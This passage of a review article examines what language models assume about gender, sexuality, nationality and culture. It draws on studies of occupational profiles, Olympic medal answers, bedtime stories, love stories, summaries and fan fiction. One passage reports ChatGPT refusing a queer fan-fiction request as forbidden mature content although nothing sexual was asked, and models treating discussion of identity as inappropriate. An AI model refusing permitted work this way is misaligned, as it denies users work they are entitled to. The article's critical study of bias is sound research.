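Most models gave nearly everyone in a given job the same gender. In the typical occupation, the share of profiles with the same gender was 100% for DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% for GPT-4, and 89% for Gemini. Someone who used GPT-4 to invent a hundred accountants for a product test could easily get a hundred people of the same gender.

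The models usually matched the real majority gender in a job. In 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model, they reversed it, and 20 of those 27 reversals turned a mostly male job into a mostly female one. Women are 23% of American chefs, yet all four models made most chefs women. Gemini made 78% of engineers women, compared with 15% in the workforce. These reversals are more informative than the study's overall averages, which conflict. One part of the paper describes women as "modestly overrepresented", while its pooled statistical model estimates that they are underrepresented by about six percentage points in a typical job.

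A surplus of women isn't inevitable either. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (Dimgba, Oba and colleagues, 2025) found a difference of only about 2% between men and women in stories about 25 occupations, even before any attempt to reduce it. Where the split was uneven, it favoured women. With the paper's remedy in place, Claude wrote exactly 12 stories about women and 12 about men for 21 of the 25 jobs. If an independent coin toss decided the gender in each story, only about four of the 25 jobs would split exactly evenly. Presumably some instruction or earlier output kept the numbers balanced, a very different setup from that of Chen and colleagues, who sent the same prompt in separate sessions.

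### When models cast mostly men

A more recent study, which used some of the same kinds of roles, found a shift towards men. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male When Generating* (2026), Kazemi, Popli and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.1, on 12 occupations and 10 household tasks. They first asked each model directly who usually does each job or task in the United States, India, Kenya or Nigeria. They then asked for a video, podcast, film or image featuring a person from that country doing the job or task, without mentioning gender.

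The direct answers were fairly close to those of 695 people the researchers surveyed in the four countries. Averaged over the roles, the models' direct answers were 44% male, while their generated scripts and descriptions were 66% male. For cooks, the figure was 16% in the direct answers and 79% in the scripts and descriptions. The researchers caution against treating these percentages as exact, because they had to convert answers such as "most often men" into numbers. They also scored scripts with no clear gender as halfway between male and female, so the 66% is probably not a simple count of men.

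The shift was large in Hindi and Yoruba, smaller in Swahili and absent in Hausa. When the researchers wrote about India, Kenya and Nigeria in English, the shift was too small to be statistically significant, so a company that tested its model only in English could miss it.

Kazemi and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier results to differences in roles, nationalities and languages, and to whether a study infers gender from names or from pronouns. Language can't be the whole explanation, since in English they report the exception only outside the United States. The type of output may also matter. A request for a film script could lead a model to follow the conventions of films, where male characters outnumber female ones by about three to one, while a request for a worker's profile might not. Nobody seems to have tested this by asking the same models for both scripts and profiles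 about the same jobs. Until someone does, it is too general to say that models overrepresent either women or men.

### Whose Olympic final?

A factual question can leave gender open too. Many Olympic events have a men's and a women's competition, so "Who won the rowing eights in 2012?" could refer to either. A good response would include both results or a question about which one the person means.

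In *Sports and Women's Sports*, Biester (2025) asked six models about the medals in 338 team events from 1988 to 2021, half of them men's and half women's. The models answered each question once with the gender stated and once without. Biester then calculated three scores, each running from −1 (favours women) to +1 (favours men).

- Knowledge: when the question states the gender, how much more accurate the model is about men's events than women's.
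- Explicit bias: when the question leaves it out and the answer names a gender, an answer with only the men's medallists scores 1, only the women's −1, and both 0.
- Implicit bias: when neither the question nor the answer mentions gender, how much better the answer matches the men's medallists than the women's.

In 2012, Germany, Canada and Britain won the men's medals in the rowing eights, and the United States, Canada and the Netherlands won the women's. An answer that lists Germany, Canada and Serbia includes two of the three men's medallists and one of the three women's. Its implicit score is 2/3 − 1/3, or about 0.33.

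The percentages in the table are the share of answers that each score covers. Some answers gave no results at all.

| Model | Knowledge | Explicit bias | Implicit bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | 0.22 (69%) | 0.03 (31%) |
| GPT-4o | −0.01 | 0.13 (86%) | 0.28 (14%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.05 | 0.06 (41%) | 0.11 (50%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.03 | 0.04 (44%) | 0.29 (53%) |
| Mistral Nemo | −0.02 | 0.13 (36%) | 0.16 (63%) |
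| Mistral Large | 0.01 | 0.09 (78%) | 0.27 (21%) |

The models could give the women's results about as accurately as the men's, so missing information doesn't explain why their answers favoured the men. The explicit bias is fairly small, and a user who sees "in the men's event" can ask again. The implicit bias is worse for users because the answer looks complete, so only someone who already knew the results could tell that it covers the men's event.

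The implicit scores also understate bias. The same countries often win medals in both the men's and women's events, so even a perfect list of the men's medallists in the 2012 eights would score only 0.67. Mistakes also move the score towards zero, which may be why GPT-4o mini, one of the least accurate models, seems almost unbiased.

The default depended on the sport. The average score across all six models was 0.43 for fencing and 0.36 for swimming, but close to zero for basketball and volleyball. For artistic gymnastics it was −0.32, so the models tended to give the women's results. Gymnastics is one of the few sports that people associate with women and that American television has covered largely through women's events. The models seem to have answered about whichever competition gets more attention, which in most sports is the men's.

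### Plans for sons and feelings for daughters

Even when a name or a word like "daughter" indicates a character's gender, a model can add a personality and a plot that fit the stereotype. In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) looked for this in 96 stories by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. They gave each chatbot two openings with each of 12 names, most of them South African. In one, the character gets out of bed, and in the other, the character collects a matric certificate, the South African school-leaving qualification.

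ChatGPT gave Schalk, a character with an Afrikaans man's name, a dated list of plans that ended with joining the engineering society at university. Grok gave Nompilo, a character with a Black woman's name, "a familiar weight in her chest". In an article for Daily Maverick, a South African news site, the two researchers summed up the difference: "She has a feeling. Schalk has a future." The parents also followed a pattern, with stoic fathers who smelled of engine oil and mothers who cried and hugged people, although the openings mentioned at most a "family".

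These examples are weak evidence about gender. Schalk and Nompilo differ in race as well as gender, and the two passages come from different chatbots. They also seem to come from different openings, and a story that starts with a school certificate is more likely to mention plans than one that starts with getting out of bed. Jean, one of the main examples of a character defined by relationships, has a name that the researchers chose as ambiguous. They call the study exploratory and give no counts. A test that changed only Schalk's first name and pronouns, with many stories for each version, would be much more convincing.

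In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words, changing only whether the listener was a son or a daughter. The storyteller was one of 12 people, such as a mother or an uncle, and the family came from one of 35 countries. After removing refusals and failed outputs, they had 62,873 stories.

Counts of words from published lists showed that stories for sons had 8.5% more words about agency (acting and achieving) and 6.7% fewer about communion (warmth and relationships). Words for assertiveness were 18.9% more common in the sons' stories, and words for sociability 14.4% less common. The balance between agency and communion tilted the same way in all 15 models that produced enough usable stories, though the tilt in one, Mistral 7B, was too small to be certain.

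The pattern is clear across so many stories but slight in any one of them. Agency words rose from about 32 to 35 per thousand, which is roughly one extra word in every two or three 150-word stories, too small a change for any parent to notice.

Word counts are also an imperfect measure of what a story is about. When three people compared 50 pairs of stories, their judgments of warmth matched the counts fairly well (a correlation of 0.67), but their judgments of agency matched so weakly (0.25) that the result could be chance. The evidence that daughters get warmer stories is therefore stronger than the evidence that sons get more active heroes.

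The experiment varied the gender of the child hearing the story and let the models choose the hero. If the models often matched the hero's gender to the child's, some of the difference between stories for boys and stories for girls could come from how the models write about boys and girls in general. Isolating the effect of the child's gender would require keeping the hero's gender fixed and changing only the child's.

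## What do models assume about couples and sexuality?

Models usually write couples as a man and a woman unless the prompt rules that out. In the largest test, from 2023, fewer than 3% of love stories had any other kind of couple. Treating a person or couple as straight without evidence in the text is a heteronormative assumption. It also affects rewrites, because a model that assumes a couple is straight can guess one partner's gender from the other's.

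### Guessing a gender from a partner

Kotek and colleagues give three examples from their April 2025 test of rewrites:

- Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband", who then comes home from work. GPT-4o made him "her husband", apparently inferring that anyone with a husband is a woman.
- A writer tells a friend that Emma has just broken up with them. Gemini 2.0 Flash turned Emma into "his partner", so it took someone with a girlfriend to be a man.
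- A writer is about to marry Kelsey and can't wait to "call her my wife". In Gemini's comic version, Kelsey has agreed to "make an honest man out of me". The model inferred that anyone with a wife is a man, although the more usual idiom, "an honest woman", would have suited two brides.

The researchers class all three as "misgendering". But the quoted texts don't give the person's gender, so "gendering" is the better word unless the guess was wrong.

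Some of these guesses are better than others. Most people with a girlfriend are men, so "his" was probably right about Emma's ex. Eli is usually a man's name, but GPT-4o assumed Eli was a woman because Eli had a husband. It could have avoided guessing by writing "Eli's husband".

The models didn't always make this inference. Another writer in ProText, whose message is almost the same as the one about Kelsey, is marrying Joselyn and looks forward to calling her "my wife". GPT-4o wrote neutrally of "their engagement". When a customer was buying a present for "my husband", Gemini wrote "their husband". The journalistic prompt produced both neutral versions, but it also produced the mistakes about Eli and Emma, so it doesn't explain the difference.

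How often this happens is unknown because the 2.2% of rewrites with incidental errors includes errors that don't involve couples. Kotek and colleagues also conclude that when a source did use "he" or "she", the few remaining changes of gender all came from heteronormative assumptions. If so, models sometimes change a stated pronoun to make a couple heterosexual, but none of the three examples shows this.

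### Sarah, Marcus and the night shift

Staying neutral is harder in a love story, which has to introduce both partners. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small 2024 model, for a very short, realistic love story about a nurse, with named characters. The prompt didn't specify a gender for the nurse or the partner.

Anthropic let developers write the first words of Claude's answer, and the model then continued as if it had written them itself. Rios-Sialer used this to make some stories begin "At the altar, the nurse and", either alone or followed by "his partner", "her partner" or "their partner". Each version produced 201 stories. Three other models (Claude Opus, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) then answered four yes-or-no questions about each story. The table gives the average share of yes answers.

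| Forced opening | Female nurse | Male nurse | Different-sex couple | Same-sex couple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 1.7% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 91.7% | 2.3% | 94.9% | 3.3% |
| The same, plus "his partner" | 11.6% | 86.7% | 68.3% | 19.9% |
| The same, plus "her partner" | 99.2% | 0.7% | 99.2% | 0.7% |
| The same, plus "their partner" | 79.1% | 3.5% | 89.9% | 0.7% |

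When the opening was not forced, none of the judges found a same-sex couple. The stories clearly showed mode collapse. The nurse was nearly always named Sarah, and the man she fell for was named Marcus. They typically met during a hospital shift, did small kind things for each other, and settled down without drama.

The judges had to answer no when in doubt, so the stories not counted in the 72.6% for female nurses did not necessarily have male nurses. A story might say only that Sarah worked in intensive care, without using the word "nurse". Claude Opus found a female nurse in 60% of the stories and GPT-5 in 86%, but each found a male nurse in only 1.5%.

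For comparison, Rios-Sialer estimates that at most 16% of nurses would be in same-sex couples. The estimate is deliberately high because it uses the highest published rates of nurses who identify as lesbian, gay or bisexual (41.8% of men and 12.0% of women), from a survey with a self-selected sample, and assumes they all have same-sex partners. The real figure is surely much lower, but even at 3%, 201 stories should include about six same-sex couples, and the chance of getting none would be about one in 450.

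When the opening said "his partner", a fifth of the stories had a same-sex couple. Rios-Sialer concludes that the model associates male nurses with gay relationships. The results for "her partner" support this, because almost none of those couples were same-sex even though the opening also used the word "partner". Male nurses in the survey were only about three and a half times as likely as female nurses to be gay or bisexual, whereas the corresponding ratio in the model's stories was almost 30. Lesbian nurses were almost absent from the stories, whatever the opening.

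Most of the male nurses still had a female partner, often called Sarah. In nine stories, the judges found that the nurse was a woman even though the opening said "his". One of these begins with the nurse and his partner exchanging vows, then explains that the man was once in hospital with appendicitis and the woman was his nurse, so "his" refers to the patient.

When the opening said "their partner", 90% of the stories had a man and a woman, although the phrase might have led to a nurse who uses "they". Rios-Sialer thinks the model treated "their" as referring to the couple. The experiment could not count non-binary nurses, because the judges' questions covered only men and women. One story with the shorter opening pairs a nurse called Maya with Jordan, a newly qualified nurse, and uses "they" for Jordan throughout.

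All of these results come from one small model and one prompt about a profession that most people associate with women. They show how strong a default can be, but other models and other kinds of love story should be tested separately.

### How rare are other couples in love stories?

Earlier studies used broader prompts and more models. In *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*, Gillespie (2024) gave each of five prompts 50 times to ChatGPT, Google's Bard and two modes of Microsoft's Bing AI, between 29 March and 14 April 2023. Two prompts were about couples. One asked for a story in which two people meet, fall in love and live happily ever after. The other asked for one in which two people want to marry but their parents object, leading to an argument at a holiday gathering.

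Gillespie and at least two assistants sorted the stories by whether the couple was straight or queer. "Queer" covers people who aren't straight or whose gender differs from the one they were assigned at birth.

| Couple | Falling in love | Parents object |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 177 | 125 |
| Presumably straight | 20 | 46 |
| Impossible to tell | 0 | 28 |
| Queer | 1 | 1 |

The "presumably straight" category covers stories that lacked a pronoun for at least one partner but otherwise resembled the straight ones. In one, Alex is a software engineer and Lena is a graphic designer. Gillespie kept these stories separate because counting them as straight would have repeated the assumption under study. Excluding every doubtful case leaves 302 straight couples and two queer ones.

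Bard wrote the only two queer stories, and in one of them the parents object because the couple is same-sex. The couple's sexuality is never the problem in the other 199 stories about disapproving parents. The holidays were almost as uniform as the couples, with Thanksgiving appearing in 139 of the 154 stories that named a holiday.

The same tools were much more careful about gender when a prompt asked for a sketch of Riley, who was bullied at school, without giving a pronoun. The tools used "they" 90 times, "he" 43 times and "she" 12 times, and avoided pronouns in another 52 sketches. Bing once wrote that Riley had "locked Rileyself in the bathroom". Nearly all the uses of "he" and "she" came from Bard. Gillespie attributes the awkward avoidance to deliberate changes by developers. If that's right, the changes affected Riley's pronouns but not the couples or the plot. Riley's gender identity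 was never the reason for the bullying, and sexuality was the reason in only five sketches. The tools didn't take the same care with a prompt about someone who faces discrimination at work, which also left gender open. The main character was female in 195 of those 200 stories, and just one character faced discrimination for being transgender.

The tools wrote a love story about two men whenever Gillespie asked for one. Gillespie argues that this solves only half the problem, because people who never ask for gay characters will never come across them. Someone who receives one straight love story also can't tell that 196 others were much the same.

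In a far larger test, *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 short texts from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 between August and November 2023. Their prompts did not specify race, gender or sexuality. A typical prompt was for a story of 100 words or less about "two American romantic partners who go on a date together". Eight of the neutral scenarios involved romantic partners, and each model wrote 1,000 stories per prompt, which gives about 40,000 stories about couples.

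The researchers inferred each character's gender from pronouns, titles and words such as "boyfriend". Fewer than 3% of the stories had a couple other than a man and a woman. To compare this with the population, they divided each type of couple's share of the stories by its share in US Census data, so a ratio of 1 would mean a match. Among couples other than a man and a woman, two women had the highest median ratio, 0.28, which means they appeared less than a third as often as in the Census data. The median ratio for two non-binary people was 0.04.

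### A model that wrote more same-sex couples than people did

An experiment from the same spring as Gillespie's had a very different result. On 17 March 2023, Beguš had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 40 stories about a human who creates an artificial human (*Experimental narratives*, 2023). In half of the stories the creator falls in love with the creation, and in the other half someone else does. The prompts used only neutral words such as "a human", "the creator" and "the lover".

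Ten of the 80 stories (12.5%) had a same-sex couple. GPT-4 wrote all ten, a quarter of its stories. GPT-3.5 wrote none, though it often left its characters without a gender. Beguš gave the same prompts to 250 American crowdworkers in 2019, and 7.3% of their stories had a same-sex couple.

GPT-4 was also one of the five models that Shieh and colleagues tested. If a quarter of its love stories in that study had involved same-sex couples, those alone would have made up 5% of the love stories from all five models, but same-sex couples appeared in under 3%. The choice of model therefore can't fully explain what Beguš found. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4 in the months between the two studies, but the prompts are a more obvious difference. Beguš's prompts described a human in love with an artificial human, which is already an unconventional couple, whereas Shieh and colleagues' prompts about two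 Americans on a date suggest an ordinary one.

In Beguš's study, GPT-4 swapped the traditional gender roles fairly freely but usually wrote straight couples. Of its 20 stories in which the creator was also the lover, 11 had a male creator and a female creation, seven had the reverse, and two had two women. If the model had chosen each character's gender separately, in the same overall proportions, about ten of the couples would have been same-sex.

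These numbers are small, and the stories weren't all independent. GPT-4 wrote one story about a relationship between three people, and its next story continued the plot. Still, the experiment shows that a default to straight couples can weaken a lot when the prompt changes, so a rate from one kind of love story shouldn't be applied to all of them.

### Losing a character's sexuality

In the cases so far, the prompt or source didn't specify sexuality, and the model assumed it. A model can also omit queerness that its source states, or include queer characters but stereotype them. Of these problems, only assuming that someone is straight is strictly an addition, because an omission adds no claim and stereotyping concerns how the model portrays queer people.

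An omission can lead to an addition later, as happened in *Generated Straight*, part of an online project about GPT-5 and lesbian films. The project's author asked GPT-5 for loglines (one-sentence plot summaries) of existing lesbian films. GPT-5 dropped the word "lesbian" and wrote about vague dilemmas, such as a choice between duty and "the life they secretly long for". The author then asked GPT-5 for an image based on each logline, without mentioning that the films were lesbian.

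Of the 17 images, nine showed two women, six showed a man and a woman, and two showed one person. The result depended on the nouns used for the characters in the logline. The logline for *The Handmaiden* used "heiress" and "handmaiden", both words for women, and the image showed two women. The logline for *Imagine Me & You* used "graphic designer" and "free-spirited local", and the image showed a straight couple. The image for *Portrait of a Lady on Fire*, a film about two women in love, also showed the heiress and the painter as a straight couple.

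Neither step looks like much of an error by itself. The logline is vague but not false, and the image fits the logline. But anyone who saw only the image would think the film was about a man and a woman.

The author also asked for posters based on new titles that GPT-5 had invented for the films, and none of the 17 posters looked queer. This is weaker evidence, because the titles tended to be generic phrases like "Golden Evening", which contain no information about a couple. The project is also a single case with one image per logline, so a second attempt might produce a different split.

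In *Dear Narrator*, the blogger Soleliu describes giving a chatbot a 20,000-word story based on real events and asking it to analyse the characters. The chatbot described Jack, the narrator's gay best friend, as a "missed romantic opportunity". It may have assumed Jack was straight, or it may have lost track of a detail in a long text. The second explanation is at least as likely, because the chatbot also described the narrator's toxic ex-boyfriend as a missed opportunity, called a volatile character "gentle" and confused the order of events. Soleliu doesn't name the model, and it isn't clear how plainly the story states that Jack is gay.

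In June 2023, Harding and Wagner had ChatGPT write 300 pieces of fan fiction, a genre in which fans write new stories about existing characters (*Remember, love knows no boundaries and comes in many forms*, 2025). The pieces were about Harry Potter, the television series *Supernatural* and the pirate comedy *Our Flag Means Death*. Half of the prompts asked only for fan fiction, and half asked for queer fan fiction.

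The main romance in *Our Flag Means Death* is between two men, Stede Bonnet and Edward Teach, better known as Blackbeard. None of the 50 stories from the plain prompt paired them. One hinted at a romance between Bonnet and Anne Bonny, a real pirate who hadn't yet appeared in the series.

ChatGPT may have left out the couple because it had no information about them. The series began in 2022, and according to Beguš, OpenAI had reportedly trained its models of that period on data up to September 2021. Teach rarely appeared even when the prompt asked for a queer story, and notes that ChatGPT attached to some stories also suggested that it had little information about the show. Few of the plain stories for any of the three series contained a romance, so there were few couples that ChatGPT could have misrepresented.

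### Queer characters as a type

Stories written from prompts for queer fan fiction were mostly about being queer. Characters nervously named their identity or confessed their feelings, and the person they told often felt the same. Harding and Wagner found no negative reaction to any of these disclosures. In one story, two students start an official LGBTQ+ alliance at Hogwarts, the school in Harry Potter, with a teacher's support. These scenes are pleasant individually, but they leave out other parts of queer people's lives, such as friendships, adventures and bad days that don't involve coming out.

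Some stories hardly followed the request. Asked for a queer romance, ChatGPT paired Draco Malfoy with Hermione Granger, a boy and a girl. Either character could be bisexual, but Harding and Wagner treat the pairing as a straight one labelled queer. A few times, ChatGPT refused because it was "not allowed" to write mature content, although the prompt had asked for nothing sexual. In *We Don't Talk About That*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund report that models writing stories in Swedish and English could also treat discussion of identity itself as inappropriate.

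Queer characters had a much harder time when they appeared in stories without being requested. In the stories that Shieh and colleagues collected, openly gay or transgender characters most often lost their homes after coming out. In one by Claude 2.0, a social worker rushes to hospital to help a teenage girl whose parents have thrown her out for being gay. The pattern rests on few examples because such characters were rare. The researchers count only a dozen in the workplace stories, ten of them in a role that needs help from someone else.

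A non-binary character called Alex appears in 32 of the models' stories about couples and money, and depends on a partner in all 32. The prompts required one person to pay for the other, so if chance had decided who paid, Alex would have done so in about half of the stories. Straight couples were also unequal, but less so. When one partner had more money or control over it, that partner was the man in 66% of stories.

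Elizabeth's story is also an example of marking. The plot depends on the girl being gay, while Elizabeth's sexuality never comes up. The plain fan fiction follows the same convention. Harry Potter spends an evening at home with his wife, Ginny, and their three children, and no character in any of those 150 stories says they are straight.

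## What do models assume about ethnicity, nationality and culture?

Summarization models have inferred people's nationality from their names, even when the source text gave a different nationality. In fiction, models seem to choose a Western setting when the prompt names no place, and they use national clichés when it names a country. There is much less evidence for these assumptions than for those about gender, and the main experiment on names used models that are now old.

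### Names that override the text

In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) collected the opening paragraphs of more than 9,000 people's Wikipedia pages, all of which state the person's nationality. They replaced each person's name with the name of someone from another country and left the rest of the paragraph unchanged. They then had a model summarize the paragraph and checked whether the summary gave the nationality associated with the new name instead of the one in the text.

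One paragraph is about Antoine Richard, a former athlete from France who was national 100-metre champion five times. Steen and Markert renamed him Naoki Tsukahara. BART, one of the older summarizers they also tested, wrote that Tsukahara "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother". The paragraph doesn't mention his parents or Tokyo.

Overriding a stated nationality is a worse error than calling a social worker "she", because it contradicts the source. The experiment doesn't show what the models do when a text gives no nationality, but a model that overrides a stated one would probably also assume one when it is missing.

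Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, later used the same biographies to retest BART and to test Flan-T5, another older model. The table shows the share of summaries with the wrong nationality, by where the new name came from.

| Model | The Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (Ladhak and colleagues) | 2.8% | 13.1% | 27.1% | 3.7% |
| Pegasus (Ladhak and colleagues) | 0.6% | 1.4% | 4.6% | 1.6% |
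| BART (Gupta and colleagues) | 0.8% | 7.6% | 13.4% | 0.9% |
| Flan-T5 (Gupta and colleagues) | 0.03% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.06% |

Asian names caused the most errors on average in all four tests, but the error rate also depended on the biography. In Ladhak and colleagues' results, European names caused many errors too when the biography was about someone from Asia. BART described 51% of Japanese people with a French name as French, but only 5% of Americans with a French name. It described 42% of French people with a Japanese name as Japanese.

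The new names belonged to real people with Wikipedia pages, so BART might have memorized them. To check this, the researchers tested names from outside Wikipedia. The error rate was still 26% for Chinese names and 32% for Vietnamese ones, compared with 4% for German and 2% for French names.

Pegasus made far fewer errors than BART, probably because it copies more from the source. On average, it copied about eight and a half tokens in a row, while BART copied about two. A summary that copies "a former athlete from France" can't get the country wrong. BART also made fewer errors when the researchers trained it on summaries that stay closer to their sources.

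Rewording doesn't fully explain the errors, though. The researchers also tested a version of BART in which they trained only a small set of parameters for the task. Its overall error rate was 6.7%, compared with 12.9% for the original version, even though it copied slightly less. The errors still fell mostly on the same nationalities.

### Do current models still do this?

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with current chat models, and the two closest studies test other tasks. Chat models might make the same mistake, because they reword a lot when they summarize.

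*Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) shows that language models still associate names with countries. When a model guessed the wrong nationality from a name, it got the region right 86% of the time. A model guessed that Francis Zé, who is Cameroonian, was French, apparently because the name looks French. However, a model that can guess a nationality when asked may leave it out of a summary.

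*NameBERT* (2026) looked at GPT-4o's answers to 1,041 factual questions whose answers are people's names. Only about a third were right. The wrong answers had much the same mix of nationalities as the correct answers. This is mildly reassuring, because if GPT-4o tended to replace, say, Japanese names with English ones, its wrong answers would contain too many English names. However, the totals could also be similar if it made replacements in both directions.

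### When a summary mentions ethnicity

The audit of Apple Intelligence by AI Forensics also tested ethnicity. The researchers wrote 200 fictitious news stories and made four versions of each, in which the main character was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Apple's model summarized every version ten times. According to The Decoder, the summaries mentioned the character's ethnicity at these rates:

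- White: 53%
- Black: 64%
- Hispanic: 86%
- Asian: 89%

This is an example of marking. Every story stated the character's ethnicity, so a summary that repeats it is accurate and one that omits it only drops a detail. Because the model never had to infer ethnicity, the test can't support AppleInsider's claim that the model assumes people are White most of the time.

More than half of the summaries mention whiteness, so The Decoder's description of it as an "invisible default" is too strong. The rate for Black characters is also much closer to the rate for White characters than to the rate for Hispanic characters, so the results don't divide neatly into White people and everyone else.

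The pattern can still mislead readers. Suppose a phone summarizes 400 such stories, 100 about each group. At these rates, the summaries would omit the ethnicity of 47 White, 36 Black, 14 Hispanic and 11 Asian characters. White people would then make up 44% of the characters of unstated ethnicity, although they are only 25% of all the characters. A reader who assumed that an unlabelled character was White would be wrong more than half the time, but any other guess would be wrong more often. The assumption becomes more reasonable as readers more often notice that summaries label other groups.

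The audit doesn't include summaries by people, so it can't show whether Apple's model mentions ethnicity more often than a human editor would. It also doesn't establish how often a summary should mention ethnicity, which is essential to a story about discrimination and usually irrelevant to one about a traffic accident. But since the four versions of each story differed only in ethnicity, an even-handed summarizer would mention it about equally often in all of them, unless it mattered more to the story for one group.

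Summaries can also represent some people's lives less closely than others'. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) compared interviews about people's lives with summaries by small Llama and Qwen models. The summaries reused about the same amount of wording for every group. But one Llama model's summaries were closer in meaning to the interviews of White men than to those of Black men and women, and another's were closer for White men than for White women. These comparisons measure overall similarity, so they don't show whether the model added, changed or dropped something.

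### Which client tested positive?

AI Forensics used another 900 scenarios to test whether Apple's model would connect a social trait with something bad. The test covered eight traits, including age, disability, nationality, religion and sexual orientation, according to AppleInsider. In one scenario, one of two clients is gay, and one has tested positive, but the text doesn't specify which client tested positive. In the summary, it was the gay client. In another scenario, one of two panellists is unfamiliar with the topic, and in the summary it was the panellist with short stature.

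Stereotyped inventions like these occurred in about 11% of all scenarios for Apple's model (72% of 15%) and about 3.5% for Google's Gemma3-1B (59% of 6%).

If each scenario produced one summary, Gemma would have made only about 54 inventions, too few to distinguish the 59% that matched a stereotype from the 50% expected if the model had picked a person at random. Apple's model would have made about 135, and its 72% is clearly above half.

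The 15% is far below the 77% in the same audit's test of ambiguous pronouns, possibly because a model can easily copy a phrase like "one of the clients" into a summary but usually has to replace a pronoun with a noun. Separate rates for each trait would be more useful than the pooled figure, because the rates for nationality and religion could be well above or below 15%.

These results may be out of date for new devices. Apple has since announced a third generation of its models, which it built with Google. The new generation includes an on-device model that also has three billion parameters.

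### A Western setting when the prompt names none

As with the nurse's husband, setting one story in Ohio isn't a mistake, but it matters how often a model makes that choice.

Professional writers have made some of the clearest complaints. For *Fabula* (2026), researchers developed an AI storytelling tool with writers and watched them use it to write scripts. One writer deliberately gave no clues about the characters and got people who were "white and middle class". Another reported "Caucasian western culture names". A third described a character in gender-neutral terms, and the model kept making the character a white man in his forties. These remarks show that the default is strong enough to get in a writer's way, but they don't measure how often it does, and writers may remember the annoying cases best. Firmer evidence comes from Gillespie's 2023 stories about disapproving parents, in which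 a holiday left unspecified usually became Thanksgiving.

Models may also return to the default even when the prompt specifies a background, though the evidence is slight. Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Tales*, had GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral write bedtime stories for parents who gave details such as their nationality, ethnicity or religion. They checked 100 stories by hand and found nine that didn't indicate the intended audience in their opening lines. Most of those nine were oriented towards British or American culture, whatever the parent had said.

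Better data is already public. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories from prompts that named no nationality, to see its default. The paper doesn't analyse those stories, but its dataset includes them, along with 50 stories for each of 236 countries. Comparing the two sets would show which countries' stories the default ones resemble most.

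All of these prompts seem to have been in English, which may itself suggest a Western setting. A model that sets an English story in America may well set a Hindi one in India. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) notes that earlier research on bias in generated stories mostly covered English or a few other widely used languages. It tests eight languages to separate the effect of the language from the effect of the culture in the prompt.

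### National clichés when the prompt names a country

Rettberg and Wigers used the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", changing only the nationality for each of the 236 countries. They included "potential" because without it the model tended to summarize existing novels. The model wrote the 11,800 stories in January 2025.

The Norwegian stories are full of fjords, mountains and forest spirits, and 20 of the 50 are titled "The Whispering Pines". The heroine is often called Freya, a rare name in Norway today. Rettberg, who works at the University of Bergen, also points out that deep pine forests don't usually grow beside fjords. Nearly all the Palestinian stories include an olive tree. The American stories have clichés too, with 23 of the 50 titles beginning with "The Last Train" and the trains serving small towns in decline.

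Apart from these details, the plot hardly changes. Someone lives in a small town or has just come back from the city, finds that people have lost touch with their traditions, and brings them together with a festival or another community project. In a story for Ghana, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the hero teaches them traditional dances. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp. The villagers paint murals and hold vigils until a peace agreement lets them go home.

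Rettberg and Wigers point out that this is close to the plot of Hallmark films, formulaic American television romances, except that the stories contain almost no romance. If they are right, the Western default moves from the setting to the plot when a prompt names another country, and readers are less likely to notice it there. Someone who read only one of the Norwegian stories could take it for a local tale.

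The study can't confirm this hypothesis, because it tested one small model with one prompt and had no matching set of stories by people from each country. The researchers contrast the Norwegian plot with the folk tales of Askeladden, who leaves home and wins a princess, but a folk tale is an odd comparison for a modern short story. They read only the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely, and they themselves question whether the prompt caused the similarity. Asking for "a Norwegian story" also invites Norwegian symbols, and a human writer given the same instruction might well include a fjord.

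The prompts in Rooein and colleagues' study invite clichés less directly. One example is "I am an Asian parent. Write a bedtime story for my daughter", which describes the family but doesn't ask for a story about Asia. The models still based the setting on the parent's background. When the parent was Middle Eastern, 76% of the stories took place in a desert, and when the parent was White, 74% had a magical setting. For Egyptian parents, 61% of the stories were set in a desert, although most Egyptians live along the Nile.

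Some strong associations are accurate. Mountains were the setting in 99% of the stories for parents from Tajikistan, which is extremely mountainous. But a Tajik child who hears many of these stories will hardly ever get one about the sea or a spaceship. Villages were less tied to a particular country. They were the setting in 88% of the stories for Chinese parents and 78% of those for German parents.

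The names and themes also reflected the parent's background. The word most closely associated with African-American parents was "Kofi", a Ghanaian name, followed by "ancestor". The top words for White parents were "forest" and "Lily". Rooein and colleagues conclude that stories for non-Western children emphasize heritage, tradition and family much more. Stories for Sri Lankans were the most similar to one another, and stories for Italians varied the most.

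The researchers also trained a simple program to guess the parent's background from the story. It distinguished developed from developing countries with 89% accuracy, compared with 54% for always guessing the more common answer. They take this as a sign of strong implicit signals. But they removed only words such as "girl" and "boy" before the test, so the program could still use names like Kofi. Because a story can contain a local name without containing a stereotype, we can't tell from the 89% accuracy whether the stories were stereotyped.

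### What readers in India noticed

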